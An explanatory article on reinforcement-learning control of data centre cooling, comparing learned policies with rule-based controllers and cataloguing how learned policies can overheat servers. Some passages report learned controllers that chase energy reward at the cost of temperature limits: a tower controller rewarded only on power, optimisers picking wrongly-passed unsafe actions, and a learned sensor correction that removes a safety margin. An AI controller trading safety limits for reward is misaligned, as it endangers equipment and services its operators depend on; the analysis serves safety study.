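# Reinforcement learning for data centre cooling: overheating risks, DeepMind's 2018 safeguards and rule-based control priors

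## How data centres are cooled and how rule-based controllers run them

Reinforcement learning for data centre cooling uses a learned controller to decide how hard a data centre's fans, pumps, chillers and cooling towers should run. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by scoring their results, either as it acts or from records of past operation. In cooling, the score depends mostly on energy, and rises as the plant uses less electricity. But a controller that saves energy by cooling too little can let computers overheat, which can damage servers or interrupt the services that run on them. Operators who try learned control have therefore tended to keep their older, hand-written rules available. Google, for example, kept its rules as the backup when it gave a learned system direct control.

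Learned controllers are usually compared with those rules and often use them as a safety fallback. How well the rules serve either purpose depends on the system they control, starting with how it removes heat from the building.

### From the server to the cooling tower

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. In an air-cooled data centre, the servers stand in racks arranged in rows, with a cold aisle on one side of each row and a hot aisle on the other. Air flows from the cold aisle through the servers, which heat it, and into the hot aisle. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes this airflow at a large Google data centre. A physical barrier usually closes off the hot aisles to keep the two streams of air from mixing. Sensors along the racks measure the cold-aisle temperature and the difference in air pressure between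 neighbouring aisles. The right pressure difference keeps cool air moving over the servers. Without it, the small fans inside the servers have to move more of the air, which they do less efficiently.

The hot air then passes through an air handling unit, a machine on the server floor that cools the air with chilled water and blows it back into the cold aisle. Each unit has a fan with adjustable speed, which controls the airflow, and an adjustable valve, which controls how much chilled water runs through the unit. Sensors measure the temperature of the air entering the unit, the air leaving it and the water entering it. The floor that Lazic and colleagues worked on had many dozens of these units.

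The water leaves the air handling units warm and flows to the chiller plant. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a plant works. It reports trials that DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane ran in commercial buildings, which use the same kind of machinery. A chiller is a large refrigerator that moves heat from the chilled-water loop into a second water loop, the condenser loop, which carries it to a cooling tower outside. Instruments in the plant record water temperatures, flow rates, power use and which machines are running. The controller can start and stop chillers and pumps, and change each chiller's target temperature.

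In the cooling tower, fans draw outside air through the warm water, and some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it. The tower cannot cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth and is lower in dry air than in damp air. On a cool, dry day, the towers may provide all the cooling without the chillers. When the wet-bulb temperature is not much below the temperature of the warm water, the chillers have to run. Operators can adjust the tower fans and the temperature of the water the tower sends back.

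Each of these adjustments shifts work from one machine to another. Cooling the tower water further takes more fan power but reduces the power the chiller needs. If the chiller makes its water colder, it uses more power, but the air handling units can run their fans more slowly. The best balance changes with the weather and the server load, neither of which the cooling controller can set.

Air alone is not enough to cool dense racks, so they also need liquid cooling. A coolant distribution unit pumps liquid past the servers and transfers their heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, has 25 such units, each paired with a group of racks. A controller can adjust the coolant's temperature, its flow rate and, in some designs, the valves that divide the flow among groups of servers.

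### Measures of efficiency and limits on temperature

A data centre's energy efficiency is usually measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. A PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity went to computing. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, report an average of 1.52, down from 2.50 in 2007. At 1.52, a site uses 0.52 units of energy on cooling, power conversion and everything else for each unit that reaches the computers, or about a third of its total. The average has changed slowly for years because old buildings stay in service. It also counts small and large sites alike, and new large ones routinely report 1.3 or lower, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026).

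Cooling's share of the total varies just as much. *Energy demand from AI*, an analysis by the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts it at about 7% in efficient "hyperscale" data centres, the very large sites that cloud companies run, and at over 30% in less efficient enterprise ones. A controller that cuts cooling energy by a fifth would therefore save a little over 1% of the electricity at the hyperscale sites and 6% or more at the enterprise ones. Even the smaller saving adds up across all data centres, which the IEA estimates used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Their demand grew by 17% the following year, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

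One flaw in PUE that matters for controllers is that it counts the fans inside servers as computing equipment. If an operator lets the room get warmer and the server fans speed up, PUE can improve while the site's total energy use rises. Donnellan and colleagues note that PUE leaves out, among other things, the trade-off between temperature setpoints and the efficiency of the computing equipment.

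Engineers measure the efficiency of the chiller plant alone in kilowatts per ton, where a ton is a rate of heat removal equal to roughly 3.5 kW. The figure is the electrical power the plant needs to remove one ton, so lower is better. If the servers give off 1,000 kW of heat, or about 286 tons, a plant running at 0.7 kW per ton draws about 200 kW. Because the measure divides power by load, it does not get worse merely because the servers are busy. This makes it easier to compare one day with another, although weather still affects the figure.

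The temperature limits mostly come from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, whose *Thermal Guidelines for Data Processing Environments* reached its fifth edition in 2021. That edition Data Center Dynamics' *The common misconceptions of using the ASHRAE thermal guidelines* still treats as the current one. The guidelines apply to air at the inlet of the equipment, not to the room as a whole or to the chips. They give two kinds of range. The recommended range is the one that equipment makers advise for reliability and performance, and for ordinary air-cooled equipment it is 18 to 27 °C. The allowable range is the wider band within which the equipment should still function, and it depends on the class of hardware:

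| Class | Allowable inlet temperature |
|---|---|
| A1 | 15 to 32 °C |
| A2 | 10 to 35 °C |
| A3 | 5 to 40 °C |
| A4 | 5 to 45 °C |

Most data centre hardware belongs to class A1 or A2, as TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines* explains. The fifth edition left these temperatures unchanged but added H1, a class for high-density servers, which need cooler air, with a recommended maximum of 22 °C.

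Mission Critical's *Things Are Getting Hotter* records that the first edition set the recommended range at 68 to 77 °F (20 to 25 °C) and the second widened it at both ends. ASHRAE's *Energy and Thermal Efficiency* recommends raising the supply air temperature within the permitted ranges, along with better containment and airflow control, partly to save fan energy. A data centre therefore tends to cost least to run near the warmest temperatures its servers tolerate, and any controller designed to cut costs will move towards them.

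### Local loops

Conventional control has two layers. At the bottom, a large number of local loops each hold one measured quantity at a setpoint, the target value for that quantity. Most of them are PID controllers. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that the controller adds up:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here *u* is the command to the device, *e* is the error, and the three constants *K* are weights that an engineer tunes by hand. For a water valve on an air handling unit, the error could be the temperature of the leaving air minus its setpoint, so a positive error means the air is too warm. The proportional term opens the valve further when the current error is larger. The integral term adds up past error, so a small error that persists keeps opening the valve until the error is gone. The derivative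 term responds to how the error is changing, and eases the valve back if the air is already cooling quickly.

Suppose the proportional weight is 5 percentage points of valve opening per degree of error, the integral weight is 1 point per degree for each minute the error lasts, and the derivative weight is 2 points for each degree per minute of change. If the air has been 2 °C too warm for three minutes and has just begun to cool at half a degree per minute, the proportional term is 10 points, the integral term is 6 and the derivative term is minus 1. The controller adds these and opens the valve 15 points beyond its starting position.

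A loop like this needs no model of the building, but it uses only its own sensor readings.

### Supervisory rules

In most chiller plants, Luo and colleagues write, a sequence of operations turns equipment on and off and chooses the setpoints for the lower-level control loops. This sequence is a programmed set of rules based on experience and basic physics. A typical rule might be "start a second chiller when the load has stayed above 400 tons for ten minutes, and stop it when the load has stayed below 340 tons for fifteen". The waiting times and the gap between the two thresholds are meant to keep a chiller from switching on and off repeatedly, which wears it out.

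Fixed thresholds work for machines that are either on or off. To set temperatures, many controllers use "trim and respond", a method in ASHRAE's Guideline 36, which is a collection of standard control sequences. The controller moves a setpoint slowly in the direction that saves energy (trim) until downstream equipment signals that it needs more cooling, then moves it back quickly (respond).

A full set of numbers for a data centre appears in the work of Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025), in *LC-Opt*, who built a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling and adapted Guideline 36 as its rule-based controller. Every two to five minutes, the rules count requests from each cabinet of servers:

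- 3 requests if the temperature has been above a critical threshold for two minutes
- 2 requests if it has been above a lower, warning threshold for two minutes
- 1 request if the servers are more than 85% busy and getting warmer
- 0 otherwise

If the total is zero, the coolant setpoint rises by 0.1 °C. If the total is two or more, the setpoint falls by 0.3 °C for every request. A total of one changes nothing. The setpoint always stays between 18 and 30 °C.

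A similar rule sets the temperature of the water returning from the cooling tower. It also trims the setpoint upwards by 0.1 °C, and responds only when the coolant setpoint is 18.9 °C or less, close to its 18 °C floor. The table follows both setpoints through six steps on a day cool enough that the weather-based limits on the tower have no effect. The starting points, 24.0 °C for the coolant and 21.0 °C for the tower water, are invented.

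| Step | Condition of the cabinets | Requests | Coolant setpoint | Tower water setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 24.0 °C | 21.0 °C |
| 1 | All comfortable | 0 | 24.1 °C | 21.1 °C |
| 2 | All comfortable | 0 | 24.2 °C | 21.2 °C |
| 3 | Cabinet A busy and warming | 1 | 24.2 °C | 21.3 °C |
| 4 | A above warning level, B busy and warming | 3 | 23.3 °C | 21.4 °C |
| 5 | A still above warning level | 2 | 22.7 °C | 21.5 °C |
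| 6 | All comfortable | 0 | 22.8 °C | 21.6 °C |

The coolant column shows that the method is cautious, lowering the setpoint quickly and raising it slowly. Two steps of response lowered the setpoint by 1.5 °C, but trimming it back up to 24.2 °C takes fifteen quiet steps, or between 30 and 75 minutes. One warm cabinet is therefore enough to keep the whole plant colder than necessary during that time.

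The tower column shows that the tower rule kept raising its own setpoint throughout the episode, because the coolant setpoint never came near 18.9 °C. The gap between the two temperatures, which moves heat from one loop to the other, shrank from 3.0 °C to 1.2 °C just when two cabinets needed more cooling. Each rule is sensible on its own, but for a time the two had opposite effects on cooling.

The rules account for weather through the wet-bulb temperature. The tower setpoint must stay at least 2.8 °C above it. An efficient target is 3.5 °C above it, and if the setpoint drops more than half a degree below that target, the rules raise it to the target. On a day with a wet-bulb temperature of 20 °C, for example, a tower setpoint of 22.9 °C would rise to 23.5 °C. This stops the fans from running at full speed to try to make the water colder than the air allows.

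### Why operators trust the rules, and what the rules waste

A main argument for rules is that people can read them. The coolant rule above fits on half a page, and an engineer who finds the setpoint at 22.7 °C can work out why in a minute. A learned policy can't be read this way. Naug and colleagues tried to make their learned cooling-tower controller readable by training a decision tree to copy it, but the tree had 1,695 nodes and was 17 levels deep. Naug and colleagues wrote in the slides for their talk that no operator will deploy a controller that they cannot understand or trust.

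A control sequence that has run a plant through several summers has also been tested by heatwaves and failed pumps, and staff have corrected it along the way. The people who write the rules leave margins because too little cooling can cost far more than too much. A degree of unnecessary cooling adds slightly to the electricity bill, but overheating can cause an outage. In the Uptime survey, 71% of operators who had suffered a significant outage in the past three years, from any cause, put the cost of the worst one at $100,000 or more.

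The same survey asked operators what they would let an adequately trained AI system do. Most (71%) would trust it to analyse sensor data, but only 31% would let it choose settings such as cooling setpoints within pre-defined ranges, down from 35% the year before, and 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. The survey did not specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that some respondents had consumer chatbots in mind. The figures are therefore poor evidence about reinforcement learning in particular, but they show that its advocates still have many operators to persuade.

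Rule-based controllers waste energy partly through their safety margins. Lazic and colleagues describe existing controllers as fairly simple, somewhat conservative and hand-tuned to particular equipment, and report that setting up the controls for a new server floor typically takes weeks. The tuning becomes less accurate as equipment wears and loads change. Even if nothing changed, Luo and colleagues point out, there are too many possible combinations of setpoints for anyone to write rules close to the optimum for every condition.

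A subtler drawback of local control loops is that they regulate a proxy for the cold-aisle temperature, which is what matters to the servers. The cold-aisle temperature responds slowly and depends on several air handling units at once, so a simple loop has difficulty controlling it. On the floor that Lazic and colleagues studied, each unit's PID controller instead regulated the temperature of the air leaving that unit and the pressure at nearby sensors.

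Because the loops worked independently, they could also settle into a state where some units did very little while others ran at their maximum to compensate. Google used supervisory software to nudge them back towards balance.

A control loop with readings from only one cooling unit can waste power because it cannot balance fan speeds across units. In the ideal case, a fan's airflow rises in proportion to its speed, but its power draw rises with the cube of its speed. If one of two identical fans runs at full speed and the other at 40%, together they draw 1 + 0.4³ = 1.064 times the full power of a single fan. Running both at 70% moves the same amount of air for 2 × 0.7³ = 0.686 times that power, a saving of more than a third.

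### Whether the rules keep servers within their limits

The *LC-Opt* benchmark gives some reason to doubt that rule-based controllers are wasteful but safe. That view is a natural one, as is the view that a learned controller gives up some safety in exchange for savings.

Naug and colleagues, at Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oak Ridge, started from a detailed physical simulation of Frontier's cooling system and added controls for the coolant, valves and towers. Their main experiment used a small plant with two cooling towers and five cabinets, each with three groups of servers. They measured how often the server groups stayed in an "ideal" range of 20 to 40 °C, using workload and weather data that were not used to train the learned controllers. The Guideline 36 rules, the standard rule-based method, kept the server groups in that range 76.92% of the time.

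They then replaced the rules piece by piece with learned controllers, using each of two common training algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). "Power" is the average power of the cooling towers.

| Controller | In range, PPO | Power, PPO | In range, SAC | Power, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline 36 rules throughout | 76.92% | 237.3 kW | 76.92% | 237.3 kW |
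| Learned control of the towers only | 79.21% | 246.5 kW | 44.61% | 208.4 kW |
| Learned coolant temperature and flow, no valve control | 64.91% | 217.6 kW | 55.05% | 235.2 kW |
| Learned coolant temperature, flow and valves | 77.13% | 217.4 kW | 57.11% | 242.9 kW |
| Everything learned, decentralised actions | 78.24% | 218.1 kW | 79.31% | 213.8 kW |
| Everything learned, centralised actions | 90.46% | 207.4 kW | 80.18% | 216.2 kW |
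| The same, with a separate output for the valves | 95.63% | 206.5 kW | 84.33% | 225.3 kW |

The best learned controller kept the servers in range 95.63% of the time and used 13% less tower power than the rule-based controller. Part of its advantage came from sending more coolant to the server groups that were producing more heat, while the rule-based controller sent coolant to groups that were idle or nearly idle. However, one lightly loaded group got less coolant under the learned controller and occasionally ran slightly warm, which Naug and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

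However, some learned controllers did worse than the rules. Under PPO, the version that set the coolant's temperature and flow but could not move the valves kept the servers in range only 64.91% of the time, 12 percentage points less than the rules. It also used 8% less tower power, so it would have looked like an improvement if judged on power alone. Under SAC, three of the six learned configurations did worse than the rules. In the most extreme case, which used learned control only for the towers, tower power fell by 12% and time in range fell to 44.61%. The tower controller's reward depended only on low power consumption, so training did not teach it to keep the servers in range.

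The researchers also moved the best PPO controller, without retraining, to four larger simulated plants. It beat the rules on temperature in all of them, with 96.28% against 71.92% at ten cabinets and 92.61% against 83.08% at twenty-five. In the fifteen-cabinet plant it used slightly more tower power than the rules, 560.7 kW against 548.6 kW. In the paper's figures, 83.08% is the rules' best temperature result at any size, although the slides for the talk describe their performance as collapsing in the twenty-five-cabinet plant.

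The 76.92% figure proves less than it might seem to. Some of the remaining 23% was time when the servers were below 20 °C, which wastes energy but does not overheat them. The percentage also doesn't show how far temperatures went outside the range, and a server group at 41 °C is in a very different condition from one at 60 °C. The 20 to 40 °C range applies to the server groups themselves and is not an ASHRAE inlet range.

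There are also reasons to doubt the baseline. ASHRAE did not write Guideline 36 for data centres, and the benchmark uses the researchers' own adaptation of it. The guideline's general method caps how far a setpoint may move in one interval, but the adaptation's published rules for the coolant do not. If all five cabinets passed the critical threshold together, the setpoint could drop by 4.5 °C in a single step. An experienced plant engineer might well have tuned the rules to perform better. The results also give only one figure for each configuration, without showing how much it would vary if the training were repeated.

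Still, I would not dismiss the result as an artefact of simulation, since a real sequence of operations has also broken its constraints. 

The evidence shows only that fixed rules do not guarantee that temperatures stay within limits, and that replacing them with a learned controller can make matters much better or much worse.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

In work on learned cooling, the *state* is the set of readings the controller uses to make a decision. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, it was 50 numbers, such as temperatures, flow rates and whether each machine was on, recorded every five minutes. An *action* is one complete set of commands, in their case 12 values covering setpoints and on/off switches. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. A sequence of operations is a policy that people wrote by hand.

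The *reward* is the score for each step, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward over time. Luo and colleagues used the negative of the plant's energy consumption over five minutes. Other researchers also include temperature. Mostakim, Batley and Saha (2026), in *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications*, trained controllers for a simulated data centre with a reward that subtracts one penalty for electrical power and another for any temperature outside 18 to 27 °C. If the second penalty counts the degrees by which a zone leaves that range, their weights mean that one degree of overheating in one zone lowers the reward as much as 20 kW of power use. A policy would then score higher by letting a zone reach 28 °C if that saved 25 kW.

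*Exploration* means trying actions whose effects are uncertain in order to learn from them. A controller that has only ever run the chilled water at 7 °C has no data on what happens at 10 °C. To get that data, a person or program has to try 10 °C, and on a working plant the trial takes place while the plant is cooling servers.

A *constraint* is a limit that the policy must respect regardless of the reward. Luo and colleagues distinguish two kinds. An action constraint limits the controller's commands, for example by forbidding any chilled-water setpoint above 10 °C. The controller can always obey it by discarding commands that break the limit. An observation constraint limits a measured result, such as the temperature of the cold aisle. To obey it, the controller must predict the effects of its actions, and the prediction may be wrong.

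## How a learned cooling policy can overheat servers

A learned policy overheats servers if it undercools them for long enough. How long that takes depends on how much heat the servers produce and what else in the building can absorb it.

### How fast an air-cooled hall heats up

Air flowing through a server carries away its heat, and warms by

$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{\rho\,c_p\,V}$$

Here *P* is the servers' power and *V* is the airflow. The density of air, *ρ*, is about 1.2 kg per cubic metre, and *c_p*, the energy that warms a kilogram of air by one degree, is about 1,005 joules. If the servers in a small hall produce 100 kW and draw 8 cubic metres of air per second, the air warms by about 10.4 °C as it passes through them.

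Now suppose the cooling units supply only 4 cubic metres per second, still at 24 °C. The server fans keep drawing 8, so the other half has to come from hot exhaust air that leaks back to the front of the racks. This warms the inlet air, which makes the exhaust hotter still. The temperatures stop rising when the smaller flow of air back to the cooling units is hot enough to carry away all 100 kW. If *f* is the share of the servers' air that comes from the cooling units, the inlet temperature settles at

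$$T_{\text{inlet}} = T_{\text{supply}} + \Delta T\,\frac{1-f}{f}$$

When half the air comes from the cooling units, the inlet temperature settles at about 34.4 °C, above the 32 °C limit for class A1 hardware.

| Share of air from the cooling units | Inlet temperature |
|---|---|
| 100% | 24.0 °C |
| 90% | 25.2 °C |
| 80% | 26.6 °C |
| 70% | 28.4 °C |
| 60% | 30.9 °C |
| 50% | 34.4 °C |
| 40% | 39.5 °C |

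The first cuts in airflow cost little, and later ones cost much more. Going from 100% to 90% adds about 1 °C, but going from 50% to 40% adds about 5 °C. The servers' own fans can make this worse. If they speed up in response to the heat and draw 10 cubic metres per second instead of 8, they pull in more exhaust, and the inlet settles at 36.4 °C. (The extra airflow does help the chips, so they don't warm by as much as the inlet air.)

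If all cooling stops, the heat stays in the hall. If 300 cubic metres of air absorbed all of it, the air would warm by 10 °C in about 36 seconds. Real halls heat up more slowly because the racks, servers and walls absorb heat too. Suppose the hall contains 8 tonnes of metal, which takes about 500 joules per kilogram to warm by a degree. If the metal warmed at the same rate as the air, a 10 °C rise would take about seven minutes. In practice the metal warms more slowly than the air, so the air temperature rises 10 °C sooner than that.

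Chilled water can delay overheating for longer. Five cubic metres could absorb 100 kW of heat for about 35 minutes while warming by 10 °C, but only if the pumps and fans keep running.

A controller that acts every five minutes, like the one in the trials by Luo and colleagues, may therefore react late. If cooling fails just after a decision, the hall with 8 tonnes of metal warms by at least 7 °C before the next one. The controller then needs up to a minute to choose an action, and a chiller needs time to start. Lazic and colleagues used a 30-second interval, which loses much less time. Local control loops and protective switches should respond to a sudden failure before either controller does. A learned policy that chooses setpoints is more likely to cause a partial shortage of cooling, like the ones in the table, and then correct it slowly.

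A failure on 15 July 2026 at a Dutch data centre that Google uses shows how fast a hall can heat up in practice when cooling stops. According to Google Cloud's incident report (2026), a 3-millisecond voltage drop knocked the chiller controller offline, so it never signalled the water pumps to restart. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was flowing. Storage equipment raised a high-temperature alert 8 minutes after the fault, and six storage clusters shut down automatically after 68 minutes. The hall reached 44 °C after about two hours. That is far slower than the calculation for air alone, although one row of servers had lost power in the same event and was no longer adding heat. Staff eventually restored the water flow by switching the pumps to manual.

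### Less time with liquid cooling

A single rack of AI servers can draw 100 kW, as much as the whole hall in the example above. With liquid cooling, the time available to react depends on which part of the system fails.

Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so a flow of 2 litres per second can remove 100 kW while warming by only 12 °C. But the rack holds little water. If its pipes and the metal plates on its chips held 20 litres and the flow stopped, 100 kW would warm that water by 10 °C in about 8 seconds. Processors slow down or switch off when they get too hot, which usually prevents permanent damage but interrupts their work.

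A fault further away, such as in a chiller or cooling tower, leaves more time to respond if the pumps keep running. A loop holding 2,000 litres would take about 14 minutes to warm by 10 °C. A policy that acts every few minutes could still help in that case, but it would be too slow for a stopped pump, which needs a local device that responds within seconds.

Liquid cooling also creates new ways for a policy to overheat servers. In the simulated plant that Naug and colleagues built, the valve openings for the groups of servers in a cabinet must add up to 1, so a policy can only send more coolant to one group by taking it from the others. If a group with a nearly closed valve suddenly becomes busy, it may overheat before the policy next adjusts the valves.

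Such sudden changes are a concern with AI workloads. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, write that high-density workloads make the load more variable and reduce the margin for error. They add that lost work could make a major cooling failure at an AI training site expensive, even if no customer noticed.

### Exploration

Exploration is the most direct way for a learned policy to cause overheating. Luo and colleagues tested a controller that explored in 5% of its decisions. At one decision every five minutes, that is about 14 exploratory actions a day.

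Their controller used ten neural networks to predict the effects of each action, and treated disagreement among their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. Disagreement over energy use counted against an action in ordinary decisions but in its favour in exploratory ones, since trying an action with uncertain effects would teach the controller more.

The controller first discarded any action that it predicted would break a limit, with a margin for uncertainty, so its exploration was far from random. But this check relied on the same networks that the exploration was meant to improve, so it was weakest where they had the least data.

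Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* that the risk is especially high during early exploration in the real environment. A policy can overheat simulated servers repeatedly without consequences, but its first bad action in a working data centre could cause an outage.

### Predictions outside the training data

A policy can also overheat servers without exploring, if it relies on predictions about conditions it has never encountered. Suppose a controller has only supplied between 80% and 100% of the servers' airflow, and its model fits a straight line to the results. The line closely matches the first three rows of the airflow table above. At 50% airflow, it predicts an inlet temperature of 30.4 °C, within the A1 limit, but the true temperature is 34.4 °C.

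Real models are more flexible than a straight line, but that doesn't make up for missing data. In an early version of the model that Luo and colleagues used, predictions often didn't depend on the controller's actions, because the old rules had rarely varied those actions in the logs. When this happens, the model predicts the same temperature for a safe setting as for one that would overheat the servers.

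Searching for the action that uses the least energy makes prediction errors more dangerous. At each step, Luo and colleagues' controller considered up to 100,000 candidate actions, removed those it predicted would break a limit, and usually chose the remaining one with the best energy score. Suppose half of 100,000 candidates are unsafe and the check wrongly passes one unsafe action in 10,000. Even with that low error rate, five unsafe actions remain. Since cooling too little generally saves energy, at least in the short run, those five are likely to have some of the best energy scores, and the controller may well choose one of them.

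A margin based on disagreement among the ten networks reduces this risk only if their predictions differ. All ten learned from the same data, so they could all make the same wrong prediction, and their agreement would make it look reliable.

### Delayed effects

A policy can miss mistakes whose effects appear after the period it predicts. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the model predicted the next 15 minutes, which was long enough to judge a change in water flow but too short to judge whether to turn off a chiller. To limit wear, the plant's constraints let chillers turn on and off at most once every two hours, so the controller had to predict whether the remaining chillers could provide enough cooling for that long.

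For example, a plant with two 500-ton chillers might have a load of 450 tons at 9:00. Turning one chiller off would save energy, and a 15-minute prediction shows no problem, so the policy turns it off. At 9:40 the load rises to 560 tons. The remaining chiller is now 60 tons (about 210 kW) short, and the two-hour limit keeps the other off until 11:00. If the loop holds 20 cubic metres of water, it warms by about 1 °C every six or seven minutes, and by 12 °C before the second chiller is available. If staff noticed the problem, they would presumably override the limit long before then.

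Luo and colleagues dealt with this by using hand-written rules to choose how many chillers to run, while the learned model chose most of the other settings. They also excluded the chillers' running order from the trial because its effects took weeks to appear.

In a data centre, rack temperatures respond slowly to changes in cooling, which creates a similar problem on a shorter timescale. A policy can reduce cooling several times before the first reduction has had its full effect, when the effects of the later ones are still to come.

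### Changes in equipment and weather

A model that was accurate when it was trained can become unsafe as the plant changes. Luo and colleagues describe how minerals, dirt and biological films build up inside a chiller over months or years and reduce its capacity. A model that learned from a clean chiller will overestimate how much heat a dirty one can remove. Cleaning the chiller causes the opposite error, which wastes energy but is much less dangerous. The software that passed the controller's commands to the equipment also changed several times during the trials.

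Retraining helps a model adjust when the plant changes, but the adjustment may be slow. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on all the data collected so far. A month produced about 10,000 examples and a day about 300, so after one month a new day made up about 3% of the training data. If the plant changed overnight, nearly all the examples would still come from before the change.

In extreme weather, a learned policy faces unfamiliar conditions without spare cooling capacity. In the trials, the learned controller saved less energy when the weather was hot and the load was high. One possible reason, according to Luo and colleagues, is that the equipment was already close to its maximum, which left the controller fewer choices. Running near the maximum also leaves less room for error, because a policy that undercools slightly on the hottest day of the year may not have the extra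 cooling available to make up for it an hour later, as it could on a mild day.

In cold weather, some plants can switch to "free cooling", which doesn't use the chillers' compressors. The two modes have different controls and limits. Plants switch between them much less often than they adjust a setpoint, so a policy has fewer examples of the switch to learn from.

### Faulty sensors

A policy gets server temperatures only from sensors, which can fail in many ways. Luo and colleagues found sensors that were stuck on one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings. A few used different units from the limits meant for checking them. Impossible readings are fairly easy to catch, but a sensor stuck at 24 °C is more dangerous because its readings look like those from a well-cooled aisle.

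Lazic and colleagues protected their controller from failed sensors by using the median reading from each group of neighbouring sensors. If three sensors in a group read 24, 25 and 60 °C, the median is 25 °C and the broken sensor has no effect. But the same method could hide a real hot spot. If the three sensors correctly read 24, 25 and 34 °C, the median would still be 25 °C.

A learned policy can also go wrong after someone repairs a sensor. At one of the sites that Luo and colleagues worked on, the water supplied to the building had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), as measured by a main supply sensor. Each chiller used its own sensor to reach its setpoint, and one of these read 2 °F higher than the main sensor, so setting that chiller to 45 °F produced water that measured 43 °F at the main sensor. The controller learned this difference from the data and set the chiller to 47 °F, which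 saved energy and kept the water within the limit, at 45 °F on the main sensor.

Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it was one while the sensors stayed the same. But they also report that technicians recalibrated chiller sensors, which caused a large jump in the readings. They don't say that this led to a violation. The following is an inference from their numbers, and it assumes that the two sensors agree after recalibration.

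| Controller | Chiller setpoint | Main sensor before recalibration | Main sensor after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the setpoint at the limit | 45 °F | 43 °F | 45 °F |
| Learned correction for the sensor | 47 °F | 45 °F | 47 °F |

Until the model relearned the relationship, the learned controller would exceed the limit by 2 °F because it had eliminated the safety margin left by the simpler controller's colder water. That colder water wasted energy, but it would accidentally keep the simpler controller within the limit.

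This assumes that the chiller's sensor was the faulty one, which Luo and colleagues do not specify. If the main sensor was reading 2 °F too low, the water was already at 47 °F, and recalibrating it would only reveal this.

An error of 2 °F (1.1 °C) in the water temperature would rarely overheat a server by itself, since the air handling units can usually compensate by opening their valves. It matters more on a hot day when the valves are already fully open. In these trials a large enough violation would also have returned control to the rules automatically.

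### Penalties that allow rare, severe overheating

A policy can do exactly what its training rewarded and still overheat the servers if the training limited only the average amount of overheating. Yang and colleagues point out that limiting the average safety violation across episodes can still permit a very large violation in a particular episode.

Suppose a cooling policy may exceed the temperature limit by an average of 0.1 degree-hours per day, where one degree-hour is 1 °C above the limit for one hour. Exceeding it by 0.1 degree-hours every day would hardly matter. But a policy could also stay within the limit for 364 days and then let the temperature rise 12 °C above it for three hours. That policy would meet the constraint, because it uses only 36 of the year's 36.5 allowed degree-hours, but it would probably cause an outage.

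A reward that subtracts a fixed amount for each degree of overheating has the same flaw, because it penalises 10 °C for one step no more than 1 °C for ten steps. Squaring the excess would make the first penalty ten times as large as the second, but a policy could still allow the 10 °C excess if the expected energy savings were large enough.

### Cooling outages from 2022 to 2026

The consequences of losing cooling are well documented, although none of the operators or journalists cited below attributed an outage to a learned controller.

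That is only weak evidence that learned control is safe. Operators' public reports often omit which software controlled the cooling. Donnellan and colleagues also note that Uptime's most detailed records, mostly of near misses, are confidential. If a learned policy made a dangerous decision and the older rules took over in time, the public would probably never hear about it.

On 19 July 2022, temperatures in London reached a record 40 °C, and several redundant cooling systems failed at the same time in one of Google's data centres there. Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) attributes the outage to these failures combined with the extreme heat. Engineers received the first alert at 6:33 a.m. Pacific time and shut down the servers about three and a half hours later to prevent damage. They repaired the cooling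 in about four hours, but restoring most services took another 14. Computer Weekly's *UK heatwave sparks cooling system meltdown in Google’s and Oracle’s London datacentre* reported that Oracle's London site also had cooling problems that day.

The same heatwave disabled both data centres of a London hospital trust, so neither could back up the other as planned. In its own review, Guy’s and St Thomas’ (2023) blamed poor cooling systems, ageing equipment, confused responsibilities and a slow response on the day. The failure affected 371 IT systems, including patient records and electronic prescriptions, and full recovery took weeks. In the two worst weeks, diagnostic tests fell to 68% of their usual number and admissions for planned surgery fell to 71%. The trust spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology services, and by January 2023 it had identified one case of moderate harm to a patient.

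In the best-known recent case, CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures markets, halted trading for about 10 hours in November 2025 because a data centre it uses near Chicago had overheated in freezing weather. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that the temperature inside passed 38 °C. CyrusOne, which owns the data centre, said that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before the cold arrived. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) also quotes CME as saying that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and caused several chillers to fail.

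The evidence suggests that a learned controller did not cause this outage. Carrier Management (2025), citing a confidential analysis of the outage, reported that the site was about two decades old and had not automated critical functions. Industry executives said the incident showed what can happen without basic automatic temperature controls. More generally, in a survey that Donnellan and colleagues cite, 92% of respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages. This is a reasonable argument for more automation, but it supports ordinary automatic controls as much as learned ones.

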